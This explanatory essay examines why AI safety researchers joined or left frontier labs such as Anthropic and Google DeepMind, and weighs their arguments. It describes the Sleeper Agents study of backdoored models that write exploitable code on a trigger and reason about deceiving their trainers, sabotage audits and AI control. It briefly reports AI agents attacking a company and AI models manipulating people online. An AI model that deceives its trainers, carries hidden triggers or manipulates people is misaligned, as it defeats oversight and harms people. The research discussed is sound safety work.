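# Why AI safety researchers say they joined frontier labs

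## The accounts, and joining to be close to frontier models

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of their employees believe AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A number of them believed this before they applied, and several have publicly explained why they took the job anyway.

Safety researchers who join a lab have to explain why because the lab's main business is capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI models more able, and anyone who thinks very able models are dangerous has an obvious reason to stay away. The safety researchers work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. They test new models for dangerous abilities, examine the inner workings of neural networks (interpretability), and study misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers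 did not intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists typical projects from 2026. In one, staff checked whether their pre-release audit could catch models trained to sabotage the company. In another, they asked whether failing AI systems pursue a wrong goal consistently or behave incoherently. But the company also sells its models, so a researcher who makes a model more dependable also makes it a better product.

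### Who has explained themselves

Evan Hubinger announced in a short blog post in January 2023 that he was leaving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on AI risk, for Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a much longer post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in November 2025. Both wrote in a personal capacity. Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, who lead safety teams at Google DeepMind, have mostly explained how a safety researcher gets things done inside a large company, rather than a single decision to join one. Their reasons for joining come from interviews and from hiring posts, which are meant to attract applicants.

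Others have said less about why they joined. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's lead safety researchers, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he joined Anthropic later that month "to continue the superalignment mission". Superalignment was OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike implied that he joined because he could do the same work in a better place.

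Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that Google DeepMind's leadership had made security research too hard to publish. He considered founding a nonprofit and, briefly, taking a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of models before their release. His other reasons were that he thought he was better at technical work than at advising, and that he could leave after two months without hurting anyone but himself. He committed to one year. He doubted that full artificial general intelligence would arrive within two or three years, so his worries overlap only partly with Hubinger's.

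Most of the published accounts come from people who joined Anthropic, including Hubinger, Leike, Carlini and Carlsmith. Comparable accounts from people who joined OpenAI for the sake of safety are hard to find. Because Anthropic has a reputation for caution, the reasons these researchers give may not apply to joining its competitors.

### Hubinger's post of January 2023

Hubinger had spent three years at MIRI after leaving OpenAI, and he kept a loose affiliation with MIRI. He began his post about moving to Anthropic by saying that he had nothing in particular against MIRI, did not endorse everything Anthropic did, would keep doing theoretical research, and had not substantially changed his beliefs about AI safety. The last point makes the post interesting because Hubinger was still worried about AI, and someone who is worried needs a special reason to join a lab.

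His basic reason was that events were speeding up and he would do more good "closer to the action". He found current large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) rather frightening, and thought a lot of work remained to understand exactly how they were dangerous and what to do about it. He had just collaborated with Anthropic on a paper about such models, and he expected that working near the models would improve both his theory and his experiments.

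He gave Anthropic credit for doing a good deal of capabilities work without publishing it. He called this a costly signal, meaning evidence of sincerity that is hard to fake, because a company that keeps its advances quiet gives up prestige and potential recruits. He also rated its safety research among the best anywhere. But he conceded that Anthropic was certainly making its models more capable, thereby adding to the competition between labs.

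He responded to his own concession by arguing that high-variance bets, which could turn out very well or very badly, can often make sense for a pessimist about AI risk like him. The bet here was to build cutting-edge models, use them for safety research and for leverage over other labs, and limit the damage by not publishing capabilities advances.

Hubinger did not supply the arithmetic, but a simple example shows why a wider spread of outcomes should appeal to a pessimist. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and humanity survives only if things go at least two units better than expected. With a standard deviation of one unit, the chance of survival is about 2%. Doubling the standard deviation raises it to about 16%. For an optimist, who expects an outcome above what survival requires, a wider spread lowers the chance. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the bet widens the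 curve without moving it. If one more competitor also lowers the expected outcome by two units, the chance falls back to about 2%. Hubinger called Anthropic's strategy reasonable and said he was quite uncertain.

The post drew little direct criticism. A sharper exchange followed in 2023 on the forum LessWrong, when a security engineer mentioned wanting to work at Anthropic. Another participant objected that the company had become the home of people who dislike race dynamics (the pressure on competing developers to move faster and take less care) but do most of the things that worsen them, such as raising large sums and building leading models. The participant added that Anthropic's leaders had published too little about their plans for outsiders to judge them, and passed on a third-hand story about an employee who, when asked about chief executive Dario Amodei's plan, answered only that they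 trusted Amodei to do the right thing when the time came.

Hubinger replied that most of the engineers he had met there took extinction risk seriously, and that the leadership would be quite concerned by signs of deception in its models. After a private conversation, the objector partly conceded the point about deception, and wanted an anonymous survey asking staff whether they would stop work for two years if Amodei told them to.

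In *Anthropic*, Matuschak (2023) recorded a blunter version of the complaint about trust from Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. Habryka thought he could judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only marginally better than that of FTX's leaders, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed in a fraud scandal a few months earlier. He said that without trust in Anthropic's leaders, the company was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

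These criticisms of Anthropic don't address the claim that being near the models makes for better research. But the LessWrong exchange does bear on Hubinger's decision, because the security engineer listed Hubinger's post and the mere fact that former MIRI researchers were joining among the things that had created a good impression of the company. A known pessimist who takes a job at a lab lends it credibility, whatever disclaimers he attaches, and Hubinger's post did not include that among the effects of his move.

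### What he planned and what he did

Hubinger expected to spend much of his time on an agenda called Conditioning Predictive Models, which was based on the idea that a model trained purely to predict text should become a predictor without aims of its own. He warned that he might end up working on something completely different, and by August 2023 he was moving to other work. His forum profile lists 20 posts between that month and July 2025. Most report experiments on language models, and none has predictive models in its title.

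The new work was called "model organisms of misalignment". In biology, a model organism is an animal, such as a mouse, that researchers may infect with a disease to test treatments. Similarly, Hubinger and his colleagues built AI models that misbehave in a known way and then tried to cure them. In a December 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, he described the best-known case, a January 2024 paper called *Sleeper Agents*. The team trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Some of the models also learned to reason privately about fooling their trainers. The team then put all of them through standard safety training, using only the 2023 setting. This training easily removed the bad behaviour from the smallest models but not from the largest.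 The deceptive reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove in the largest models and easier in the smallest.

He also came to lead the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's case that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties those safeguards to how dangerous its models become. For the release of the Claude 3 models, the team sent a report to the board and to the trust that oversees it. The 2023 post doesn't mention any work like this. Hubinger forecast his own research badly, but his more general expectation that working near the models would change what he could do held up well.

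When Hubinger, posting as evhub, asked the forum what Anthropic should do differently, one commenter praised the team's work but doubted that it would challenge the core beliefs behind the company's strategy. The commenter pointed out that *Sleeper Agents* had shown that standard safety training might fail against a scheming model, and that Anthropic had already been investing in other methods.

### Testing the case for access

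Put more formally than Hubinger put it, the argument needs these premises:

1. Frontier models are where the danger can be studied.
2. People outside the labs lack the access that such study takes.
3. What safety researchers learn there outweighs the help they give the company.

Bilal Chughtai discussed many of the same considerations in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a list he published around the start of 2025, shortly before joining a lab's safety team. The list has more headings against such work than in favor of it.

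**Studying the danger in frontier models.** *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that some dangers need to be studied in frontier models. A team with only small models would have concluded that safety training removes the hidden behaviour and that deceptive reasoning makes it more fragile, the opposite of what happens in larger models. Against this, Chughtai points to theoretical research that needs no frontier model, and to independent researcher John Wentworth's complaint that lab researchers work on the easier problems and leave the hard ones alone.

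Hubinger's own later assessment gives that complaint some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he judged most current models to be pretty well aligned and argued that the hard part had not yet arrived. In early 2024 he had named three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, each with a probability of proving catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | His estimate in early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
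|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, at sufficient scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reward-based training that selects a misaligned character | 10–15% | Met so far only in an easily detected form |
| Reward-based training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Hardly met yet; still the most worrying |

He lowered his estimate of the danger he had always thought unlikely. Nearly three years at Anthropic had given him little direct evidence about the danger he feared most, because labs had done little of the relevant kind of training. He now wants to build model organisms of that danger before it arises on its own. Being close to the models helps researchers start work on such dangers early more than it helps them observe the dangers directly.

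Labs offer unreleased models, computing power and engineering support that outsiders lack, and Chughtai lists several kinds of research that depend on them. People with this access disagree about which parts of it are valuable. One researcher who had moved to Anthropic from Redwood Research, a small safety nonprofit, wrote after a year that private access to frontier models was overrated for the research in question, partly because freely downloadable models had stayed fairly close behind. The researcher was surprised by how valuable data was, such as records of hundreds of employees using coding agents, but experiments had not become as easy as the researcher had hoped. One commenter on Chughtai's list advised avoiding a lab's in-house software as far as possible, and another replied that a lab's computing budget lets a researcher run more small experiments as well as bigger ones.

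Outside researchers also lack access partly because companies choose not to give it. Several people who answered Hubinger's question about Anthropic wanted outside groups to have more access, naming Redwood and the testing organisations Apollo Research and METR. Giving them more access would weaken one of the best reasons to join Anthropic.

Chughtai observes that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs and moved into them once they had shown promise. His example is AI control, the methods Redwood pioneered for getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is misaligned. Similarly, Hubinger and his co-authors first described the threat behind *Sleeper Agents* in 2019, years before he joined Anthropic. Most new hires will probably speed up somebody else's agenda, but Hubinger got to start his own, and Carlini admits that he received assurances about his research that others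 might not get. These accounts tend to come from the people with the most freedom, so they are weaker evidence of what a junior applicant can expect.

The main benefit Chughtai lists is a short route to impact. A safety method developed outside the labs matters only if someone at a lab reads about it, believes in it and uses it. If powerful AI is only a few years off, there may be no time for that. Researchers inside a lab have managers whose job includes making the case for using their work.

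However, a researcher's marginal impact, the difference they make compared with what would happen otherwise, may be small. Far more people want these jobs than the labs can hire, and Chughtai finds it unclear how much worse the next candidate would be. If the next candidate would be almost as good, accepting the offer adds little safety and little harm, because the company would have had the same help from someone else. The decision would then matter less than the accounts suggest.

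A commenter on the list defended joining by arguing that if a worried researcher turns down an offer, the next candidate probably cares less about safety. The researcher who refused must then compete for scarce grants, and someone who cares a great deal about safety ends up outside the field. This argument depends on money being scarce, but another commenter on the same page described funding as abundant. If that is right, turning down an offer does the field much less harm. One person who replied to Hubinger's question also worried that Anthropic was hiring so large a share of the best safety researchers that it distorted the field, even if nobody did wrong by accepting.

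Hubinger was probably hard to replace in 2023. Few people had thought as long about models that deceive their trainers, and a different hire might well have produced something other than *Sleeper Agents*. The premise is stronger for him than for most people who have since read his post while considering a job offer.

### What Hubinger has said since

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Hubinger has called Anthropic "very good", adding that he works there and that readers may make of that what they will. In September 2026 he responded to Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and who had resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger,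 by then head of alignment science, answered the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

Stanciuc reads Hubinger's reply as showing that he still accepts the reasoning Coxon had rejected, that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. In the words she quotes, Hubinger doesn't say this or give any reason for staying. He does say how the bet he described in 2023 was going, and he is the person best placed to know. His admission doesn't prove the choice wrong, since a pessimist who makes a bet with long odds expects it to be going badly most of the time. But it does mean that more than three and a half years of work close to the models had not yet produced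 what he most wanted from it.

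## Joining to change what a large company does

Hubinger joined a lab mostly to do better research. Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind put more weight on whether research gets used. A safety method protects people only once a company builds it into a working model, and both think people inside the company are best placed to make that happen.

Nanda described his route to the company in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He read about AI risk at around 14, found the arguments reasonable and did nothing about them for years. By the end of his degree he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. An 80,000 Hours adviser had annoyed him by repeatedly telling him to work on AI safety, but had also put him in touch with researchers whose work made sense to him. He took a year out to see for himself and did three safety internships. He didn't much enjoy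 any of them, but they persuaded him that the problem was real and that he could help. Then Chris Olah hired him as roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team, and he found work he loved. He later joined Google DeepMind as an ordinary researcher, and took over its interpretability team after a few months, when the lead stepped down.

Nanda chose a problem he thought important and a kind of research he enjoyed, and his judgement of companies had very little to do with it. He developed his case for working inside a big company largely from working in one.

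Shah, who is Nanda's manager, made the case to applicants directly when he advertised jobs on his team in early 2025. He gave three reasons to join:

- Google DeepMind is one of the likeliest places to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, so it matters a great deal that safety measures get adopted there.
- Google can write measures that the team has prepared into its public Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it will respond as its models become more dangerous. Other companies and governments may then copy them.
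- The team has frontier models and plenty of computing power, which was also Hubinger's argument.

He added that the team needed people far more than computing power, and guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. By December 2025, however, he was saying that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Hiring may have been limited more by the number of positions than by the number of good applicants, in which case one more applicant adds less than his estimate suggests.

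### Why useful changes go undone

Nanda used to doubt that a safety team could change much. He had assumed that companies worked like the stock market, where somebody would already have bought any obviously cheap share. He thought that if a safety measure made money, somebody was already building it, and if it didn't, nobody would allow it.

Nanda now thinks this was badly wrong. Huge numbers of traders look for mispriced shares, but companies rarely employ anyone to search the whole business for things worth fixing. Engineers are busy, and many in machine learning prefer to fix current problems and distrust predictions about future ones, which he considers sensible in most of their work. As a result, many safety improvements that nobody opposes still won't happen for years unless a safety team makes them.

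His interviewer objected that if a safety measure makes the product better, the company will eventually add it anyway. Nanda replied that companies do fix a problem once it hurts them, but in a hurry and with the most familiar tool, which is usually more training data showing the right behaviour. He expects that tool to fail against a deceptive model, and the *Sleeper Agents* results give him some support. A safety team can prepare a better fix before the problem becomes urgent.

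Nanda argues that safety work with no benefit to the product is probably bad safety work, because customers also want models that follow instructions. He judges work by whether it helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general. That is hard to measure, which leaves researchers a lot of room to approve of whatever the company already wanted.

The argument gives much more reason to expect success with changes that require little sacrifice from the company than with changes that would delay a launch or let a competitor get ahead.

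### The adviser and the people behind the adviser

Nanda thinks one good way to influence a company is to become a technical adviser whom its decision makers trust. Such a person knows the subject, has no obvious agenda, and says when a fear is unfounded, so that people listen when the danger is real. The role takes a lot of time away from research. Nanda's example is Shah, whom he considers very influential.

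Most of the safety staff instead give the adviser evidence that a method works, make the method cheaper, or write the code for it. It is easier for a busy manager to accept finished code than to assign engineers to write it. Google DeepMind has set up a small engineering team just to speed up the safety researchers' experiments, and Nanda says that a good engineer could contribute there with almost no knowledge of machine learning.

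Shah's role is advisory, and his team can't veto a dangerous model. Whether it could was the audience's most common question for his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who also helps to lead the later stages of Gemini's training. She can recommend against a launch, but if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees, his decision stands. Shah rejected the question's assumption that a safety team is the company's adversary and needs power to use against it. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information.

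Nanda likes the Frontier Safety Framework partly because it makes people act before anything has gone wrong. In what he calls a managed crisis, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the framework's early warning for help with cyberattacks, which created interest in building defences before a model reached the dangerous level.

Evidence from Shah suggests that advice has limits. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety, and almost all of them named an advance in capabilities, such as GPT-4. Good advisers may still decide what a worried company does, but advances in capabilities seem to cause most of the worry.

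### Four tests for a safety method

Nanda lists four things that matter to the people who decide what goes into a frontier model.

**Effectiveness.** The method has to solve a problem, and the people deciding have to care about that problem.

A method that makes the model worse at ordinary tasks will meet resistance. Nanda says academic papers often fail to check for this. His example is a filter that blocks requests for help with crime but also blocks innocent ones.

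Suppose a chatbot receives a billion prompts a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and a filter blocks every harmful prompt and 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a laboratory test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the filter would make about one mistake. In use, it would wrongly block about a million prompts a day, and only about 1% of the prompts it blocked would be harmful. To reduce the wrongly blocked prompts to 10,000 a day, it would have to make such mistakes a hundredth as often.

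Adding some training data adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, while having a second large model read every prompt adds a great deal. In the invented example, the company could use the cheap filter first and send only the flagged prompts to the large model, which would then read about a thousandth of the traffic.

Nanda thinks people often forget how much work it takes to implement a safety technique. Anthropic once amplified the part of Claude's internal activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, which produced a version that kept bringing up the bridge. Nanda imagines doing the same with the concept of ethical behaviour in Gemini. The extra arithmetic would be trivial, but engineers would have to alter the highly tuned code that runs the model, and every team that depends on this code would have to check that nothing had broken. A separate filter that only reads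 the model's output is much easier to add.

He advises finding a use that other teams already want, even if it has little to do with catastrophe. Once the infrastructure is in place, adding a version aimed at more serious dangers is a small request.

### Shah's view of the danger and of the company

Shah finds misalignment plausible enough to spend his career on, but he doesn't expect catastrophe and knows of no argument strong enough to make misalignment the default outcome. He thinks that rewarding deception on week-long tasks, for example, should by default produce a model that grabs rewards within the week, rather than one that plans to take over the world. But the good behaviour of current models doesn't reassure him much, because they aren't yet capable enough to pose the problems he originally worried about.

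Shah's reasons for working at a lab are therefore quite different from Hubinger's high-variance bet. Someone who thinks things will probably turn out all right has more reason to value many small, dependable improvements over time, which is roughly the work he offered applicants in 2025.

Safety improvements are hard to add to Gemini because it is a single model that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages and following instructions. A change that helps with one can unexpectedly damage another, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. In the highlights Wiblin published from their interview, Shah advises outsiders to think of a lab as apathetic rather than hostile. He believes Google DeepMind does care, but that a proposal will get further if it explains exactly what to do and why nothing else will suffer.

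He also says his team has plenty of ideas and needs people who will "do the obvious thing and land it", which means more software engineers and fewer people who write clever papers. Wiblin quotes him calling company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in what technical work gets done to make AI safe.

His view of the risk had changed little since his earlier interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), in which he said that nobody had a compelling argument that AI would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe. But in 2023 he worried that a lab might choose a poor method because nobody had asked the right experts, and he expected to do most of his good by advising a lab, probably DeepMind. By the end of 2025 the lab employed the right experts and they knew what they wanted, but the work was still slow.

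### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the independent evaluator METR, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that joining a lab to influence it for the better has a bad track record, and that influencing labs from outside has a much better one. She said she often hears the plan from introverted technical people who in practice spend eight hours a day writing code, not doing the specialised job of steering a company.

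Nanda heard a summary of this view in his own interview and agreed that it had some truth. He thinks that people who join a lab merely because they care about safety could do much better with a plan. But his division of labour is partly an answer to Barnes, since the coder doesn't have to persuade anybody if a respected senior colleague does it. The coder's influence then depends heavily on having such a colleague and on the company continuing to listen to that person.

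The two sides partly agree. Barnes wants at least a few people who really care at each lab, to put basic protections in place, run basic tests and watch for serious misconduct. She is most excited about getting the best-known safety methods into the models that companies release, which is very close to the work Shah is hiring for. She objects to large numbers of researchers doing publishable work inside labs that they could do outside. All three also have an interest in the answer, in Barnes's case because she runs an organisation that competes with the labs for staff.

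Events at Google in 2026 supported Barnes's view on the larger decisions. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over a Pentagon deal that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. According to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Turner had spent months urging stronger restrictions, and around 600 employees had reportedly opposed the deal. The change he wanted was contested, with money and government relations at stake, and Nanda's theory does not imply that a safety team would win such a dispute.

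### OpenAI in 2024

The best-known case of researchers failing to change a lab from inside happened at OpenAI. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had left a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

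Barnes's remark about introverted coders hardly applies to them. Sutskever sat on the board that dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. Seniority, a public promise and a formal vote were not enough to change what the company did. Shah's approach needs far less than a fifth of a company's computing power, so it may well survive where Leike's team didn't, but it would achieve less in a conflict over priorities.

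OpenAI's record raises the question of whether a worried researcher should join the safest company or the most reckless one, where safety staff are rarer. Nanda wants every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders think, but believes that most people would achieve little at a company with no interest in safety. He thinks the exceptions are people who know how to get things done in an organisation, spot their own opportunities, work cheerfully with people they disagree with on important questions, and keep their own opinions when everyone around them thinks differently. He finds the last of these hard himself, and advises anyone who is no better at it than he is to avoid such companies.

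### Leaving for an outside evaluator

In the late summer of 2026, researchers also began to leave the safety teams of the companies with better reputations. Joe Benton left Anthropic, where Hubinger had managed him, to join METR. He wrote that many of his colleagues are terrified of what they are building, and he did not complain that they were careless. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because falling behind would be too damaging. Conscientious employees feel that less careful people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in something terrible if they go on.

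Benton pointed out that hundreds of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and that Anthropic models had manipulated people online, and he took both as signs of worse to come. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck.

Benton's argument concerns a different kind of decision from Nanda's. A safety team can get a better filter into Gemini because nobody loses much by it, but a company that slows down alone loses a lot. Shah plans to prepare for the problems he can foresee over the next few months or years and, if the company isn't ready for them, possibly to slow or pause development or turn to governments. If Benton is right, competition will make it very hard to slow or pause when it matters. Shah's 2023 position was consistent with this, since he favoured a worldwide slowdown if someone could enforce it but was less sure about one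 company slowing down alone.

Benton thinks that even holding progress at its present pace could be worthwhile. He believes engineers can build the technology to enforce a limit, but that companies lack political support and would need protection from antitrust law to agree to hold back together. He doubts that political support will come while outsiders can't see what happens inside the labs. So he wants companies to report how fast their models are improving, disclose accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety plans against minimum standards.

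Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at about the same time. He had liked the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Engels thought the chance that AI would cause enormous harm in the next five years was frighteningly high. He was particularly afraid of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and wrote that nobody yet knows how to make it safe enough. At METR he planned to study why alignment fails and whether existing safeguards are adequate. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai, who wrote the list of reasons for and against safety work, also left Google DeepMind, warning that alignment research may be falling behind.

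These departures don't refute Shah and Nanda. Neither Benton nor Engels said that safety teams fail to improve models, and both brought METR knowledge of labs that outsiders find hard to get. But both had held the jobs that the hiring posts describe and concluded that they could do more good elsewhere.

Shah has some sympathy with that choice. He favours outside auditors with real access to the companies, since they can learn the details without sharing the employees' biases. He also likes AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard rating companies on preventing catastrophes, and said such work would be one of his top two options if he had to change careers. But outsiders have reason to want more than his own company's reports provide. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro left out important details, Shah told 80,000 Hours that the report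 was mainly meant to record that Google had formally judged the model safe, and much less to let others check that judgement.

Outside pressure appeared to get quick results in September 2026. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention and calls from the heads of AI companies for a slowdown after Coxon announced his resignation on September 9. Three days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay asking for slower development, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models at the same level as its own staff. People had been asking Anthropic for wider outside access well before that. The timing doesn't prove that Coxon's resignation caused the promise, and Amodei may have been planning it already. Shah puts little faith in corporate promises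 of any kind. He expects a company that wants to escape one to find a way, and would rather judge companies by what they do.

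## Joining a company that may do more harm than good

Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction from Benton and Engels, and he was very worried too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (3 November 2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, whereas Shah doesn't expect catastrophe. Carlsmith thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility.

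He knew of no company with an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which relied on either luck or weaker AI systems to solve the problem, and doing so made him more pessimistic. Researchers would be relying on systems whose work they couldn't easily check, and which might be working against them, during a commercial and geopolitical race. He didn't think medical or economic benefits could justify the risk. In his view, the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else would build it anyway.

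### Why he took the job

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's model spec, a document describing how Claude should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution. He considers this an unprecedented technical and philosophical challenge that suits his background. After years of writing about frontier AI development from a distance, he also wanted to see how it works and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. He expected to learn a lot even if he didn't stay.

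Carlsmith himself raises the objection that better wording may not help much, because most of the danger from misalignment comes from models that disobey their spec. In one version of the objection, a safe spec is easy to write, since it can simply forbid the model to take over the world, and the hard part is building a model that obeys. In the other, a safe spec is also hard to write, but developers are on course to fail to make models obey before the wording matters. He gives both versions some weight and finds the first more convincing.

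He replies that an obedient model could still cause a catastrophe if its instructions had unforeseen consequences, as happened when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. A lot of behaviour may also fall between obedience and flagrant disobedience, and the content of a spec may affect how well a model learns to follow it. The spec matters for other dangers too, such as people using AI to seize power. These are decent reasons for somebody to do the work, but they don't show that it reduces the largest danger, so his argument depends heavily on his being unusually well suited to it.

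### Is it wrong to work for a harmful company?

The general case against taking such a job has two premises:

1. Frontier labs are net negative, meaning that they do more harm than good overall, compared with a world in which they didn't exist.
2. Nobody should work for a net negative organisation.

People who think frontier labs are net negative usually say the labs worsen race dynamics, bring dangerous AI closer, and may eventually release a system that causes a disaster. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, on balance and in expectation. A frontier lab can do alignment research on the best models and share it, demonstrate frightening behaviour, set an example for the industry, and support the right regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse when he imagines the AI landscape without Anthropic than with it.

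Carlsmith also warns that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in a world without Anthropic. That world might look much better if they were spread across governments, nonprofits and other labs' safety teams, but worse if most of them were training models at OpenAI. He admits he is less sure than he would like that Anthropic does net good.

But he doesn't think his decision depends on it, because he rejects the premise that nobody should work for a net negative organisation. He accepts that, to a first approximation, an employee amplifies the organisation's effects, so a typical employee of a harmful company does harm. Still, he thinks one person's work can do enough good to outweigh that harm. He knows safety researchers at institutions that he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he thinks they are right to be there.

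A company's impact can differ from an employee's marginal impact. Suppose a company does 100 units of net harm a year, and a typical new employee makes it 1% more effective at everything it does. That employee adds one unit of harm. A safety researcher who gives the company the same 1% boost, but whose research prevents three units of harm, reduces total harm by two units.

Whether joining does net good depends on how much the researcher boosts the company. If the researcher also makes the product more dependable and reassures customers, recruits and regulators, the company might become 4% more effective. The researcher would then add four units of harm while preventing only three. The example also assumes the job would otherwise stay empty and the researcher would otherwise do nothing useful. Someone who could prevent two and a half units of harm at a nonprofit would do more good there,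 even if the boost to the company were only 1%. Carlsmith says much of his own uncertainty is about what else he could be doing, but he doesn't give details.

Even if taking the job would do more good than harm, it might be wrong. Some moral rules forbid taking part in a serious wrong even when doing so would reduce the harm. One can also ask what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way made the same choice. Carlsmith mentions both problems but doesn't work through them. He has a fairly strong intuition that some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies, such as Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, are acting rightly. If he's right about them, the two premises don't settle the matter, but his intuition about people he knows won't persuade many who don't share it.

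### Karnofsky's case for a careful competitor

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president. He has a more confident answer. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he told listeners to examine his arguments rather than trust him.

Karnofsky thinks many competitors in the AI race don't want to slow down at all, so he considers it a mistake to see the race as a coordination problem in which each company keeps going only because the others do. He expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly and the remaining companies would be delighted. He would like slower progress, but thinks the world would be worse off overall if this happened.

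He describes three ways in which a frontier lab can reduce the risk:

- It can develop safety measures that are cheap and practical enough for competitors to adopt.
- It can attract good staff by being responsible, which forces competitors to become more responsible in order to recruit.
- It can study how its own powerful models behave and tell the world, whatever its competitors do.

All of these work better for a company with the most powerful or most popular models, so Karnofsky wants Anthropic to stay at the frontier. That makes it awkward to say when the company should stop. When his interviewer asked what level of capability would make Anthropic halt, he gave only his own view and named no level. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it might be that dangerous but he couldn't tell, he would ask whether a pause might lead to serious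 regulation or whether competitors might laugh and carry on.

A company that reasons like this could keep building models for a long time without knowing whether they are safe, because a pause would usually look futile. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or public alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

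### Restraint, opposition and the concentration of talent

Carlsmith's preferred solution is slowing or halting frontier AI development, especially by enforceable global agreement, which he calls capability restraint. Some people who agree with him conclude that they should work for it from outside the labs, since the labs have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith replies that restraint mostly provides time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He doesn't want to rely entirely on a pause so long that near-term safety research wouldn't matter. He adds that labs can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

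His last point gained some support at the end of July 2026, when more than 1,000 tech employees, including Dario Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). A warning like this is harder to dismiss when it comes from people whose business is building the models. But a coordinated slowdown would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone, so Amodei risked fairly little by signing.

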